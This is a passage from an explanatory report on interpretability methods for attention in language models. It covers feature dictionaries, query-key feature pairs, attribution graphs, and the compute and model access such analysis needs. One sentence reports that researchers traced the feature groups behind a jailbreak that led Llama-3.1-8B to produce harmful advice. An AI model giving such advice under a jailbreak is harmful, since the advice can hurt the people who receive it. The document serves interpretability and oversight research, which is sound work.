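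An analyst can compute the credits first and then examine only a few heads and tokens, so there is no need to store every pair. The original log can still contain only token IDs, because replaying the text recovers the vectors. The dictionaries are the larger obstacle. They have about 8.6 billion parameters, more than the model itself, and training them on a billion tokens would take an H100 about 36 hours. Anthropic's dictionary for Haiku has about ten times as many features as this one.

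*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds matching features without training a dictionary. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains the model so that there are fewer connections to inspect. In its "opposite of large" example, five combinations of head and positions carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the output "small". This result describes the retrained model, which may not work like the original.

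The same caution applies to a public tool that *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced in April. The tool traces the small open model Qwen3-1.7B and lists the strongest feature pairs, but it replaces the attention layers with new, sparser heads. According to Luger and colleagues, such heads learn their own queries and keys, so their weights may not match those in a log.

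Even a good dictionary leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. Kamath and colleagues could not trace how Haiku recognised the correct answer to a question about the Second World War, because error terms hid the contributions from other tokens. In a joint review by several research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that errors often prevent researchers from tracing important paths. They also stress that a graph describes how the model handles one prompt, not a general algorithm.

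Interpreting the result also takes human time, because someone has to read the feature labels, group related features and design an intervention. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping and description of features, and found groups behind a jailbreak of Llama-3.1-8B that produced harmful advice. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features in each graph. On prompts that required an intermediate fact, the model recovered that step in 97 of 100 cases. They also annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and used a second model to choose which ones a person should examine. Explanations from either method still need to be tested by intervention.

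Computing feature pairs also requires more access than logging attention weights. Analysts need the vectors inside the model, its query and key matrices, and a feature dictionary that fits the model. Anthropic has all of these for Haiku, but its published studies examine selected prompts, not live requests. The company has released the HeadVis interface and a demonstration on the open model Gemma 3 1B, but to study another model, users have to supply their own program for computing the feature pairs.
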